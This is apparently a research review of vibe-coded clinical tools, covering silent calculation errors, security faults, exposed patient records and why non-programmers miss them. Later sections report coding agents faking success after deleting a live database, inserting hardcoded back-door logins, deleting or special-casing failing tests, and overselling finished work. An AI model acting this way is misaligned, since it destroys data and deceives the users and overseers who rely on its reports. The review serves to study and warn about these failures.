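| Model | Programs that ran, out of 150 | Silently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 142 | 80 (56%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 140 | 58 (41%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 102 | 36 (35%) |

Of the three models, GPT-4o mini produced programs that crashed least often but were most often silently wrong. Only 3% of its programs included code to handle bad input, compared with 16% for the three models together. One program in the study approved entry to a 10-foot trench in medium-strength soil without protection against collapse. US rules generally require protection from a depth of 5 feet, but the program used a made-up limit of 10 feet for that soil and required protection only in deeper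 trenches.

There are good reasons not to apply the 45% to clinical software. The models were small and are now old. Another AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the requests and graded the programs without being given the text of the regulations. Two software developers graded 90 of the programs and largely agreed with it, but neither was a safety specialist, so their agreement suggests that the grading was consistent, not necessarily that it was correct. Uddin also told the models to fill in missing values and took the first program each one wrote, whereas a real user might have asked for corrections.

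*Unreliable in Practice?*, an August 2026 study by Nogueira and colleagues, classified 86,726 failures, all of them visible. In 52,669 cases the computer could not turn the code into a working program, and in the other 34,057 the program stopped with an error during a test. These counts don't measure the silent error rate, so a model could have few of these failures and still make many silent errors.

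In one part of the study, researchers sent failed programs back to the model with the error message, much as a beginner does with a chatbot. For nearly every type of error that stopped the code from compiling, only about 5% to 15% of the programs then passed all their tests. The rest either still had the error or no longer had it but failed a test. A builder who keeps pasting in error messages until they stop may therefore end up with a program that produces no error messages but is still wrong. The seven models were also mostly small or old.

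### Tests from the second half of 2026

Newer models do better with a written procedure. *NIBench* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, November 2026) tested 19 models on 56 brain-scan analyses. Twelve of these had damaged inputs, such as corrupted images, and the tests included data problems that cause no software error. With step-by-step instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 55 of the 56 correctly and scored 0.994 out of 1. Without them it scored 0.949, still the best result. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, also lost only about 0.05 without instructions.

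Correct code could still lead to a wrong conclusion. Zhong and colleagues also gave these two models raw data on Alzheimer's disease and asked whether it supported 36 claims from published studies. Each model judged every claim three times. All their code gave the same results when rerun and passed the checks for data-processing errors, yet each model disagreed with the experts' answer in 29 of 108 judgements (27%).

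Neither model called a true claim false or a false claim true. They misjudged how strong the evidence was, sometimes in all three runs. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted one claim every time, although the effect appeared in only 68% of the experts' random resamples of the data. In one run it tried many versions of the analysis and found an effect in 94% of them, but all the versions used the same people, so their agreement added little evidence. GPT-6 Astra tended to be too cautious. It called the evidence on one claim inconclusive three times, even though 6 of 36 people with two early signs of Alzheimer's had developed dementia, compared with 2 of more than 340 without them.

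These are errors of interpretation. A simple dose calculator has fewer opportunities for them, and they matter more in a program that converts its numbers into a category such as "high risk".

Coding agents scored far worse on hospital records. *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026) tested them on calculating 28 clinical quantities from intensive care databases, including SOFA, a score for organ failure. To pass, an agent's output had to match the reference in every scored column, often across hundreds of thousands of rows. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, both older than GPT-6 Astra, passed in 13 of 280 runs. With clinician-reviewed guidance, they passed in 25 of 280.

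These results do not show that over 90% of the code was silently wrong, because a run could fail over one column or over missing rows that a user might spot. The reference answers also came from public research code with known clinical weaknesses. For example, its SOFA score gives zero points, the value for a healthy organ, when a measurement is missing, so an agent that handled the gap more carefully would have lost marks.

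Even so, guidance improved the average match in 26 of the 28 tasks. In a smaller test on eight tasks, plain written rules accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In the brain-scan results, all 19 models also did worse without instructions.

Clinicians who are not allowed to send patient data to an outside company might use a smaller model on their own computer, but the rates of silent error are still high. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, tested eight such models on 20 tasks that prepare data from a long-running British study of young people. The best, Gemma 4 31B, got every variable right in 75% of its attempts. Ministral 3 14B produced 95% of the requested variables, but only 55% of those were correct. The marking was also fairly generous, because a column of categories counted as correct if 95% of its entries matched.

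Human programmers also make coding errors. Nixon and colleagues cite a check of leading economics and political science journals that found such errors in a quarter of the papers.

These tests suggest that error rates have fallen, at least for the strongest models and for tasks with clear written instructions. They don't show by how much, because Uddin's 45% and the single task that Claude Opus 5.5 missed come from different problems with different marking, and many of Uddin's requests were deliberately vague. None of these studies gave a late-2026 model a task like one a clinician might give it, such as a one-sentence request for a dose calculator, and then checked the result against an independent answer.

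### The record of patient injury

In July 2026, Alqheedan and Alzughaibi reported that they knew of no injury or other incident traced to a vibe-coded clinical tool, either in academic papers or in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device problems. Their literature search was not systematic and ended in February 2026, so it could have missed earlier cases and can't rule out later ones.

They think the most likely explanation is timing, since clinicians only began to publish work on such tools in 2025. Serious incidents have already happened outside healthcare. In one they describe, a coding agent deleted a company's live database during a ban on changes, then produced fake records and messages reporting success.

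Reports might also be missing for other reasons. MAUDE depends heavily on manufacturers, which must report serious problems with their devices. A web page that a doctor made for one clinic usually has no company to collect complaints about it. If a hospital does report a problem with a larger product, it may not mention that a language model wrote the code.

The bigger difficulty is that someone has to notice the error first. If one wrong constant makes a man's eGFR come out as 39 instead of 53, his doctor might decide against metformin, and his blood sugar might be higher than necessary for years. He and his doctor would both attribute that to his diabetes. A wrong dose can also look like a clinical decision, and a patient who was already ill may get worse for many reasons.

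Some silent errors will do no harm, so the error rates in the experiments are not injury rates. A clinician may spot an absurd number, or the error may be too small to change the treatment.

The absence of injury reports is less reassuring than it would be if anyone had counted the patients whose care has depended on clinician-built software. When no injuries are reported among *n* patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true injury rate is about 3/*n*, or 1 in 100 for 300 patients. This calculation assumes that every injury would have been recognised, and it can't be done for clinician-built software because *n* is unknown.

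## Security faults and exposed patient records

The faults described so far give the clinician a wrong result. A program that stores patient records on the internet can also have a fault that lets strangers open those records while the owner sees only correct results. Ordinary use doesn't reveal this fault, because it affects only requests that the owner never makes.

### A booking system that works for its owner

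Suppose a clinic manager describes a booking system to a browser platform such as Lovable. The platform produces a login page, a screen that lists a patient's appointments, and a database that holds names, phone numbers and the reason for each visit. The database keeps these records in tables, with one row per appointment. A patient's visit to the site should go as follows:

1. The patient types an email address and a password, and the system compares them with its stored details.
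2. If they match, the system gives the patient's browser a temporary pass, which the browser attaches to every later request.
3. The page asks the database for the appointments of patient 1041, the number that belongs to this account.
4. The database checks that the pass is genuine and that its holder may see patient 1041's rows.
5. The database sends the rows, and the page displays them.

If the model left out the check in step 4, the screen looks the same, because the page sends only the number of the patient who logged in. But the page runs on the patient's own computer, and anyone who controls that computer can send other requests, including one for patient 1042. The database will return that patient's data too. If the database doesn't check the pass at all, the person sending the request doesn't even need an account.

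| Request | Sound system | Faulty system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters a wrong password | Refuses | Refuses |
| A patient logs in and opens their own appointments | Shows them | Shows them |
| A logged-in patient requests another patient's record | Refuses | Shows it |
| A stranger requests a record without logging in | Refuses | Shows it |

The manager will probably try a wrong password and a normal login, and the faulty system handles both correctly. Logging in with a second account doesn't reveal the fault either, since each account shows its own appointments. The manager would have to log in as one patient and request another's record to find it.

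The missing check is part of access control, the rules that decide which user may see or change which record. Many apps built with AI keep their data in Supabase, a database service that a web page can contact directly. There, the check is a row-level rule, which might let patients see a row only if it contains their own patient number. According to Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a security scanner, the key that a web page uses to reach the database is public by design, so the data is safe only if the rules are right. A rule can also be too permissive, such as one that lets any logged-in user read the appointments table, and so lets every patient see everyone else's appointments even though it blocks people who aren't logged in.

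In May 2025, a public catalogue of software weaknesses listed inadequate row-level rules in sites built with Lovable. According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), strangers could read and write the sites' database tables without logging in. Lovable disputes the listing on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. A clinic manager who has never heard of row-level rules can hardly protect that data.

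Programmers made the same mistake before the term "vibe coding" existed. *18th March 2024* (Willison, 2024) links to the work of a security team that found over 124 million unprotected records in 900 applications on Firebase, a similar service from Google. Only 24% of the site owners the team contacted fixed the problem.

### Exposed keys, injected text and invented packages

Programs also use secret keys, which work like passwords. One key might let a program ignore every row-level rule, and another might give access to a language model that bills the clinic for each use. A browser has to download a page's code before running it, so a secret key in that code reaches every visitor. Disguising the key helps little. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, describe a project whose written instructions called for hiding an OpenAI key by shifting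 each character one or two places, so that the builder could publish it with the code. The coding agent did this, and anyone who reversed the shift would have the key.

Injection means that a program treats text from a user as part of a command. If the booking system has a search box for surnames, carelessly written code may insert whatever the receptionist types directly into a database command. The apostrophe in "O'Brien" can then break the search, because the database reads an apostrophe as the end of a piece of text. Someone who knows this can type an entry that changes what the command does. The usual remedy is to send the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database treats the surname only as data.

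A related fault, cross-site scripting, affects the browser instead of the database. For example, a patient could type code into the "reason for visit" field of a booking. When a receptionist opens the booking, their browser may run that code with their access to records if the page doesn't mark the entry as plain text.

Programs borrow much of their code from packages, which strangers publish in public collections. A model may produce a plausible name for a package that doesn't exist, and installation then normally fails with an error message. But anyone can publish a package under an unused name, and models tend to make up the same names repeatedly, so an attacker can predict them. If the attacker publishes harmful code under one of those names, the installation succeeds without an error message. A coding agent that installs packages on its own may install the harmful package without the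 clinician ever seeing its name.

Deng and colleagues found a similar fault, in which the model wrote code that called a nonexistent encryption function (a function is a piece of code that a program can call on). The program caught the resulting error and carried on, storing secrets without effective encryption. The misspelt name for liver disease in the Charlson calculator went undetected in much the same way.

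### An audit of 200 live applications

In a June 2026 study, later revised, Deng and colleagues also measured how common security faults are. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, and collected 9,041 applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. Nearly all were web applications, and 984 of those were live online. The researchers picked 200 of the 984 at random.

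The researchers ran four AI audits on each application and got 11,150 reports of possible faults, many of them duplicates or false alarms. They merged the duplicates, used an agent to test the remaining reports harmlessly on the live sites, and counted a fault only if two researchers agreed that an attacker could exploit it. This left 1,186 vulnerabilities. They rated 65.77% of them Critical or High, and 182 of the 200 applications (91.0%) had at least one.

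| Type of fault | Number found | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64.0% |
| Injection, including cross-site scripting | 199 | 54.0% |
| Faulty login or identity checks | 176 | 51.5% |
| Weak or missing encryption | 112 | 36.5% |

In one application, a healthcare provider's platform, broken access control exposed a large volume of customer information, and an injection fault would have let an attacker take full control of the server.

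Even the 15 applications with 5,000 lines of code or fewer averaged about two faults each. Larger applications had more faults in total but fewer per line.

The 91.0% includes applications whose only fault was minor. It also comes from projects whose owners had made their code public, and a hospital's private tools could be better or worse. Deng and colleagues did not audit human-written applications in the same way, so the figure does not show that AI writes less secure applications than people do. The count looks fairly reliable, because two outside security researchers examined 20 of the projects without seeing the results and found nothing that the audit had missed. *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), by the vendor Symbiotic Security, gives a similar overall rate but reports critical flaws in only 16% of the apps.

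### Three classes of cause

Deng and colleagues read the code, its comments and its change history to find out how each fault arose. They attributed 63.4% of the faults to what they call knowledge defects. Most of these involved security requirements that nobody had stated and the model did not add. A manager who asks for a booking page is unlikely to mention that the server must check permissions, just as the clinician who asked for a kidney calculator didn't mention units.

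Some knowledge defects involved a step the agent left to the user. In one project, the agent exported the database into backup files and relied on the user to keep them out of the public code repository. The user published the files, exposing names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

Another 23.1% were objective defects, in which the agent put getting the application to work ahead of security. In one project, when a login through Supabase produced an error, the agent added a second login with a fixed username and password written into the code. This let users get past the error but left a back door in the application. Deng and colleagues traced 100 faults to repairs of this kind.

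The remaining 13.5% were memory defects, which appear when an agent loses track of a security task as a project grows. One agent added a check to a new part of an application but left 11 older entry points without it. Another wrote a login that looked up the email address and let the person in without checking a password, and the application went live with the agent's note to add the password check later still in place.

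These classes rest on the researchers' judgement, although two of them labelled every case separately and largely agreed. The researchers worked mainly from the finished projects, so they could attribute a fault to a user's insecure request only if that request remained in the files or comments. Users may therefore have asked for more than the nine faults the researchers identified as requested.

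### What reduced the faults

Deng and colleagues then tested whether different requests, tools or models would have avoided the faults. They chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the fault appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. They ran eight set-ups three times on each vulnerability, for 1,680 runs in total. The basic set-up used GPT-5.6 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model of that generation, with a short request in a beginner's words. The other seven each changed one part of it.

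| Change to the basic set-up | Runs in which the fault came back, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| None | 54 (25.7%) |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 23 (11.0%) |
| Agent has extra security instructions | 25 (11.9%) |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 (22.9%) |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 (23.8%) |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 (26.2%) |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 (39.5%) |
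| Detailed request with technical instructions | 96 (45.7%) |

Adding a few words about production more than halved the rate. Asking the agent to review its own work made a difference of only four runs, which could be chance. The stronger model did no better than the mid-range one.

The result for detailed requests is surprising because clear written instructions improved accuracy in the brain-scan and hospital-record tests. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed the technical instructions too literally and used less of its own judgement about security. Their detailed requests covered how to build the feature but did not mention the security requirement. A clinician can therefore still specify the equation, units and limits, but Deng and colleagues advise against adding technical details that the user does not fully understand, such as a method copied from a website for storing login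 passes.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the fault returned, the agent had recognised the risk. It often left a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem, which is little use to someone who doesn't read the code. In 22% of the combinations of fault and set-up, three identical runs did not all have the same result.

The percentages apply only to faults that AI had already introduced once. The researchers did not count new faults that the agents added, so the 11.0% is not the chance that an application built with the production request will be insecure. They advise treating generated applications as prototypes and not exposing them casually to real users, and they suggest checking logins, permissions and secrets before release.

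### Working code and secure code

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks for measuring the gap between code that works and code that is also secure. Each task comes from a real open-source project in which a human programmer wrote a feature with a security fault that the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked a coding agent to write it again, and ran separate tests for whether the new code worked and whether it was secure.

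The agent that produced the most working code used Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from May 2025. Its solutions passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks but both worked and were secure on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions had a security fault. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest secure score, 12.9%. All the models date from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what a clinician would get from a current one. The tasks are also harder than average by design, because a human had got each one wrong.

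Functional tests can miss security faults. In one of the solutions, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a password check that accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, but responded faster for some existing accounts than for usernames that didn't exist. A stranger could use the difference to work out who had an account, which on an HIV clinic's website could be enough to reveal a diagnosis.

Security advice in the prompt helped less in the tests by Zhao and colleagues than in those by Deng and colleagues. All the agents had already received a general reminder about security. When the prompt also named the exact type of weakness to avoid, Claude 4 Sonnet's secure score rose only to 15.1%, and its functional score fell slightly.

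Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, tests models on shorter coding tasks. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, the average model passed the security test on 56% of tasks, compared with 55% in the company's first report. GPT-5.5 did best, with 68%. Models avoided database injection 83% of the time but cross-site scripting only 15% of the time, so someone who tests only the search box for database injection could miss a more likely flaw, cross-site scripting through the "reason for visit" box.

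Veracode benefits commercially from low scores, and its averages are hard to reconcile. Coding models averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%, so the overall average of 56% must come from a different set of models or tests. The results are still notable because the scores barely changed between the two reports, while the models became much better at writing code that runs.

GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models are newer than any model in SusVibes but older than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than the mid-range GPT-5.6 model, which is a reason not to assume that each new model will be more secure, though one comparison on 70 faults is not conclusive.

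### Patient records that strangers could open

The clearest clinical case is in *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story* (Brunner, 2026). Brunner, a software developer, describes going to a medical appointment and hearing that someone at the practice had watched a video about building software with AI. That person had then used a coding agent to make a patient management system, imported all the existing patient data and put the system on the internet.

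Brunner gained full access to every patient's record in about thirty minutes, including the power to change it. *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*, by widal, explains that the database had no access control and that all the security checks ran in the visitor's browser, where a visitor can bypass them. This closely matches the faulty booking system. The practice had also added a feature that sent recordings of appointments to two outside AI services for summaries, which raises questions of privacy law even if no stranger finds the database. The case rests on one person's account, but Brunner had the skills to check the system and was among the patients whose data it held.

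Larger searches suggest that the practice was not unusual. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm RedAccess found about 5,000 AI-built apps exposing sensitive company data. One hospital app contained complaints, staff schedules and summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* cites a WIRED report of exposed hospital work assignments. Some of the apps went offline after the companies received warnings.

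Some tools had made new apps public by default. A platform spokesperson told Axios that a publicly accessible app was no more evidence of a breach than a public web page. That argument is fair for information meant to be public, but much weaker for an app that holds doctors' conversations with patients and whose owner may not know that the setting exists.

In November 2026, the German security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt published a count of Lovable projects. According to KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026), they found 34,545 that used Supabase, and 24,664 of these (71%) sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in. Many entries may have been meant for the public, such as opening hours, but 7,403 of the projects sent email addresses, which is a better sign of trouble. In one forum, strangers could read more than 200,000 chat messages.

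Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a sales page for a monitoring service, cites a study that used a different method and found a much lower rate. The security company UpGuard studied about 300,000 websites that use Supabase, not all of them built with AI. It could read tables in 16,326 of the databases, or about 5%, and 9,104 of those held personal data. But it requested only one commonly named table from each site, so it would have missed a clinic that kept its records in a table called "patients".

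According to the same page, Supabase stopped making new tables available to web pages automatically on 30 October 2026. This should prevent some accidental exposures, but existing tables keep their old settings, so a clinic's booking system built last summer is as open as it was before.

### When someone changes a record

Brunner could write to the practice's records as well as read them, and strangers could do the same on the Lovable sites in the 2025 listing. Discussion of data exposure usually focuses on privacy, but a changed record can harm a patient more directly than a leaked one because the next clinician may act on it.

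The 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 2.0 mg/dL has a correct eGFR of 38. If someone changes the stored creatinine to 1.5, an accurate calculator will show 53, and the doctor may start metformin, which the FDA advises against at his true eGFR. No test of the equation would catch this. Deleting a penicillin allergy could do harm sooner, because the empty allergy box would look the same as that of a patient with no allergies. In the booking system, a changed phone number could send a patient's test results to someone else, and a cancelled appointment could delay an eye injection by weeks.

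A user can change someone else's record by accident. If the system lets every user edit every row, a bug in the page could make a patient who updates their address overwrite another patient's. Row-level access rules would block that mistake as well as a deliberate attack.

The damage can be hard to find afterwards. A clinic needs a log of who changed what and when, but Deng and colleagues found logging faults in 28.5% of the applications they audited. Without a log, staff who discover an open database cannot tell which entries to trust. They would have to compare the records with a backup from before the exposure, which would also show every legitimate change made since then.

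AI coding agents can also delete records. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code when he realised that the site's live systems were being destroyed, including a database with years of course data. A clinic that lost its database this way might not know which patients were due for treatment the next morning. If its only backup was stored in the same systems, the agent could delete that too.

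## Why builders without programming training miss the faults

Clinicians who can't read code can still recognize an implausible result, such as an eGFR of 324, and most doctors would look for the cause. But clinical knowledge gives little protection against many of the faults described so far, because the builder sees nothing odd. These faults may produce an ordinary number, affect a kind of patient the builder never tried, or let strangers open records while the owner's screen looks normal.

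### A check with three typical patients

In their guide for clinicians, Ong and colleagues advise running the generated code, looking for errors and then testing edge cases, which are unusual or borderline inputs. A builder in a hurry may skip the edge cases, enter data for a few familiar patients and stop when the numbers look sensible.

Suppose the metformin page has the wrong constant for men (0.7 instead of 0.9), and its builder tries these three patients:

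| Patient | Creatinine (mg/dL) | eGFR on the page | Correct eGFR | Verdict on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 45 | 0.8 | 93 | 93 | Can start |
| Man, 60 | 1.0 | 64 | 86 | Can start |
| Man, 75 | 3.0 | 16 | 21 | Must not take |

All three verdicts are right, although two of the numbers are wrong. A kidney specialist might question the 64, but it is a common result at that age. The fault changes the verdict only for men whose kidney function is near one of the limits, but the builder's test cases were two people with healthy kidneys and one with severe disease.

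The code is most likely to be correct for typical patients, because the builder had them in mind when writing the request and the public code that the model learned from deals with them too. Faults are more likely in how the code handles blank fields, boundary values and rare conditions. The instructions for these cases are often in a branch, which runs only when some condition is true, so a fault there has no effect until a patient's data meets that condition.

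Choosing patients at random wouldn't help much. If a fault affects one patient in 100, the chance that none of five random patients is affected is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. The builder would need to test about 300 patients for a 95% chance of including an affected one, and would then have to know the right answer for that patient to notice the error.

Clinicians have an advantage in testing clinical thresholds. A doctor who prescribes metformin knows that eGFR values of 30 and 45 matter and can test the software with patients on either side of each. But that doctor has no particular reason to type "F" into the sex field, or to log in as one patient and request another's record.

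### Warnings and explanations

One possible remedy is to have the model explain its work in plain English, and to warn the builder to read the explanation sceptically. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with ten marketing and sales professionals who had no professional experience of programming or data science. The participants read descriptions of eight AI-generated analyses of a television company's sales and listed any shortcomings. Each task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants were paid $8, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus.

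No flaw was obvious to all ten participants, and each missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. One task asked how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tried only $1,000. Five participants noticed. In another task, an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which anyone in marketing knows about, but most participants didn't object.

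They noticed mistakes in what the AI had done more often than steps it had left out. The missing maximum dose in the paracetamol calculator is one such omission. An explanation that the calculator "multiplies the child's weight by 15 mg" would be accurate, but the reader would have to think of the missing limit unprompted.

In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu broke each explanation into clear steps, and eight of nine people spotted the pricing mistake. When the explanations also gave two alternative methods for every step, only four of nine did. Some participants found the alternatives too technical. But on four of the eight tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, so the effect was inconsistent.

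These samples are small, and the participants could only read about the analyses, whereas a clinician can also enter patients into a calculator and compare the results with known answers. But the test was also easier than real life in one way, because Virk and Liu had corrected the explanations by hand to make sure they matched the code. When a builder asks a chatbot what its program does, the explanation may not match the code.

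*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, with equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professional developers. The three groups had similar opinions of the code, and all tended to agree that it can look correct but behave incorrectly, so ignorance of the risk doesn't seem to be the main problem. But they acted differently. About 45% of professionals said they always checked generated code before using it, and only non-developers included people who never did. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on a problem because they couldn't understand the code.

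Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception-action gap". *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), their earlier review of 101 blogs, forums and similar sources, describes people who can build software but can't debug it. In the survey, more than half of the professionals did not always check either. The survey relied on self-reports, and its participants came from an online recruitment site, not from hospitals.

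Differences in practice may partly explain the gap. Participants who spent more time coding without AI checked generated code more often. Once Fawzy and colleagues controlled for such habits, being in the professional group made no significant difference. Clinicians who learn some programming might therefore get better at checking code, although a survey can't show that the practice caused the checking.

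### Comprehension abdication

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi use the term comprehension abdication for what happens when a clinician puts unread code into use, and define it as "the structural surrender of understanding to a generative system". The builder can't explain the program or predict how it will fail, and can't reliably change it without asking a model for more code.

Professional programmers also rely on code they haven't read. Someone who writes a booking system borrows packages for dates and logins, and has probably never looked inside the database. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi argue that this unread code is peripheral and that programmers can read and reason about the part they wrote, whereas in vibe coding the unread code is the product itself.

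That distinction is sound, but the number of people who could find a fault may matter more. A popular date package has many users, some of whom run into its faults and report them, and usually a maintainer. A clinic's own rules, such as when to warn about metformin, exist only in the clinic's program. If the builder hasn't read them, perhaps nobody has, and only the few people who use the page could discover a mistake.

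Reading the code doesn't guarantee finding its faults either, as the errors in the MedCalc-Bench calculators showed. A builder can also find a wrong constant without reading any code, by comparing the program's answers with independent ones. Comprehension abdication is therefore a poor predictor of whether a program is wrong. It better explains why the builder doesn't know which inputs to try, and why the builder has to repair a fault by asking the model again and hoping that nothing else changes.

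Alqheedan and Alzughaibi suggest measuring the share of the code that its owner can explain during a review. This would expose a builder who understands nothing, but a builder could pass by repeating the model's explanation. It would be harder to fake an answer if the reviewer asked what the program would do when the sex field is left blank, and then tested it.

### Automation bias and misplaced confidence

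Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output and check it too little. A doctor may overlook a problem because the computer gave no warning, or follow an incorrect instruction from it. According to research cited by Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, the bias affects experts as well as novices, and simple training does not remove it. A clinician who vibe codes is exposed to it when accepting the model's code and again when using the finished tool with patients.

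In the best-known experiment on confidence in generated code, Perry and colleagues asked people in 2023 to write security-sensitive code, some of them with an AI assistant. According to Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, those with the assistant produced more vulnerabilities than the control group but rated their code as more secure. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because its vulnerability rate is a poor guide to current models. The mismatch between confidence and quality may have lasted longer, since it depends on people as well as on the model.

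Becker and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2025, although they measured speed instead of correctness. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They expected the tools to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed they had been 20% faster, but they had been 19% slower. The tools have changed a great deal since then, but the study is relevant here because experienced people misjudged their own work even after finishing it.

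Ong and colleagues warn that beginners can feel confident in a program while its hidden problems build up. If the metformin page has given sensible answers for 200 patients, its builder will trust it more, even though nobody compared those answers with correct ones.

However, overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Virk and Liu repeatedly warned their participants and paid them to be suspicious, but the participants still missed serious flaws. Besides caution, builders need a way to check whether the answer is right.

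### Asking the model to test its own code

Many builders ask the model to write tests for its own code and soon see them pass. But the value of a test depends on where its expected answer came from.

Suppose the model reads the faulty kidney code and writes a test for a man of 60 with a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. If it works out the expected eGFR by following the code, it will get 39. The program also gives 39, so the test passes, even though the correct answer is 53. The test is useful later because it will fail if someone changes the calculation by accident, but it will also fail if someone corrects the constant, making the correction look like a mistake.

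The same thing can happen when the model writes the tests from the request without looking at the code. A surgeon might ask for a calendar that shows antibiotic drops "for the first seven days after surgery". The model could count the day of the operation as day one, while the surgeon meant to start counting the next morning. If the tests count the days the same way as the code, they will pass even though the calendar stops the drops a day early. Separate runs of a model often make the same mistake, so starting a new chat doesn't reliably solve this.

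*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues, 2025) includes a programming exercise with a similar ambiguity. The task is to add the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. Programmers usually count positions from zero, so for the list 3, 4, 5, 9 the expected answer is 3 + 5 = 8. Someone who counts from one would find 4 and 9 in the even positions and answer 9, since 4 is not odd.

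Ribeiro and colleagues showed CodeLlama 7B a program for each reading. It gave a higher probability to the one their answer key counts as wrong, and its stated confidence didn't favour the right one either. Across four models, a signal the researchers extracted from the models' internal activity separated right from wrong code better than stated confidence did, but a chatbot's user has no access to that signal. The models were small and old, and they judged finished programs instead of writing tests, so this is only indirect evidence about a current model that tests its own work.

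The more recent security tests by Deng and colleagues suggest the same thing, since asking the agent to review its own changes made almost no difference.

Explanations of code have the same weakness as tests. A model might describe the faulty page as "an implementation of the 2021 CKD-EPI equation", which is what the code was supposed to be. That description would reassure a clinician who recognises the name, but the wrong constant would still be in the code.

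### Agents that cheat on tests

A careful builder might take the expected answers from an independent source and tell a coding agent to keep working until every test passes. This is much better than letting the model invent the answers, but the agent can still make a test pass without making the code correct.

The faulty code gives 39 in the test whose correct answer is 53, so the test fails. The agent should find the wrong constant and replace it, but it could instead change the expected answer to 39, delete the test, or add a special case that shows 53 whenever the patient is a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.5. With the special case, the test would pass, but the eGFR of nearly every other man would still be too low. Someone who sees only the list of passed tests can't tell a real fix from these workarounds, but trying a patient who isn't in the tests would expose the special case.

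Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and it happens in real projects. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent asked to convert a set of tests to a new format. The agent deleted a test that kept failing, then reported the conversion as complete, with a green tick. It mentioned the deletion in its working notes, but the quoted part of its summary for the user listed only the conversions.

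Zhang used a language model to screen about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for this kind of overselling. Severe cases appeared in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that did the study. These figures exclude milder cases. Different models, tasks or users could explain the difference between the two rates. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found agents that had switched off the checks inside tests. In its records for one software benchmark, at least 0.2% of attempts succeeded that way.

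Models cheat far more often in tests designed to reveal cheating, and the rates vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, with a reward-hacking benchmark that covers 20 models and 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and that the seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

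Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than tampering with tests. It includes an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was using. The percentages therefore don't predict how often an agent will fake a test result in a clinic's project. They suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, but a builder on a browser platform may not know which model is writing the code.

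The goal a builder sets may matter too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on leading models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated as well, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". A builder who catches a special case should probably remove it from the project completely, since another agent might copy it.

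Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a dependable safeguard. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes cybersecurity tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which five leading models took forbidden shortcuts without being prompted to cheat. When asked, they acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time. Hacking exercises are very different from dose calculators, but a builder who can't read code similarly depends on the agent's own report.

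### When a model's review does help

Newer models can be good at finding faults, and clinicians should use them for this. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 helped audit the MedCalc-Bench calculators. In the eye-disease study, Claude nearly always ran the missing statistical checks once the researchers asked for them.

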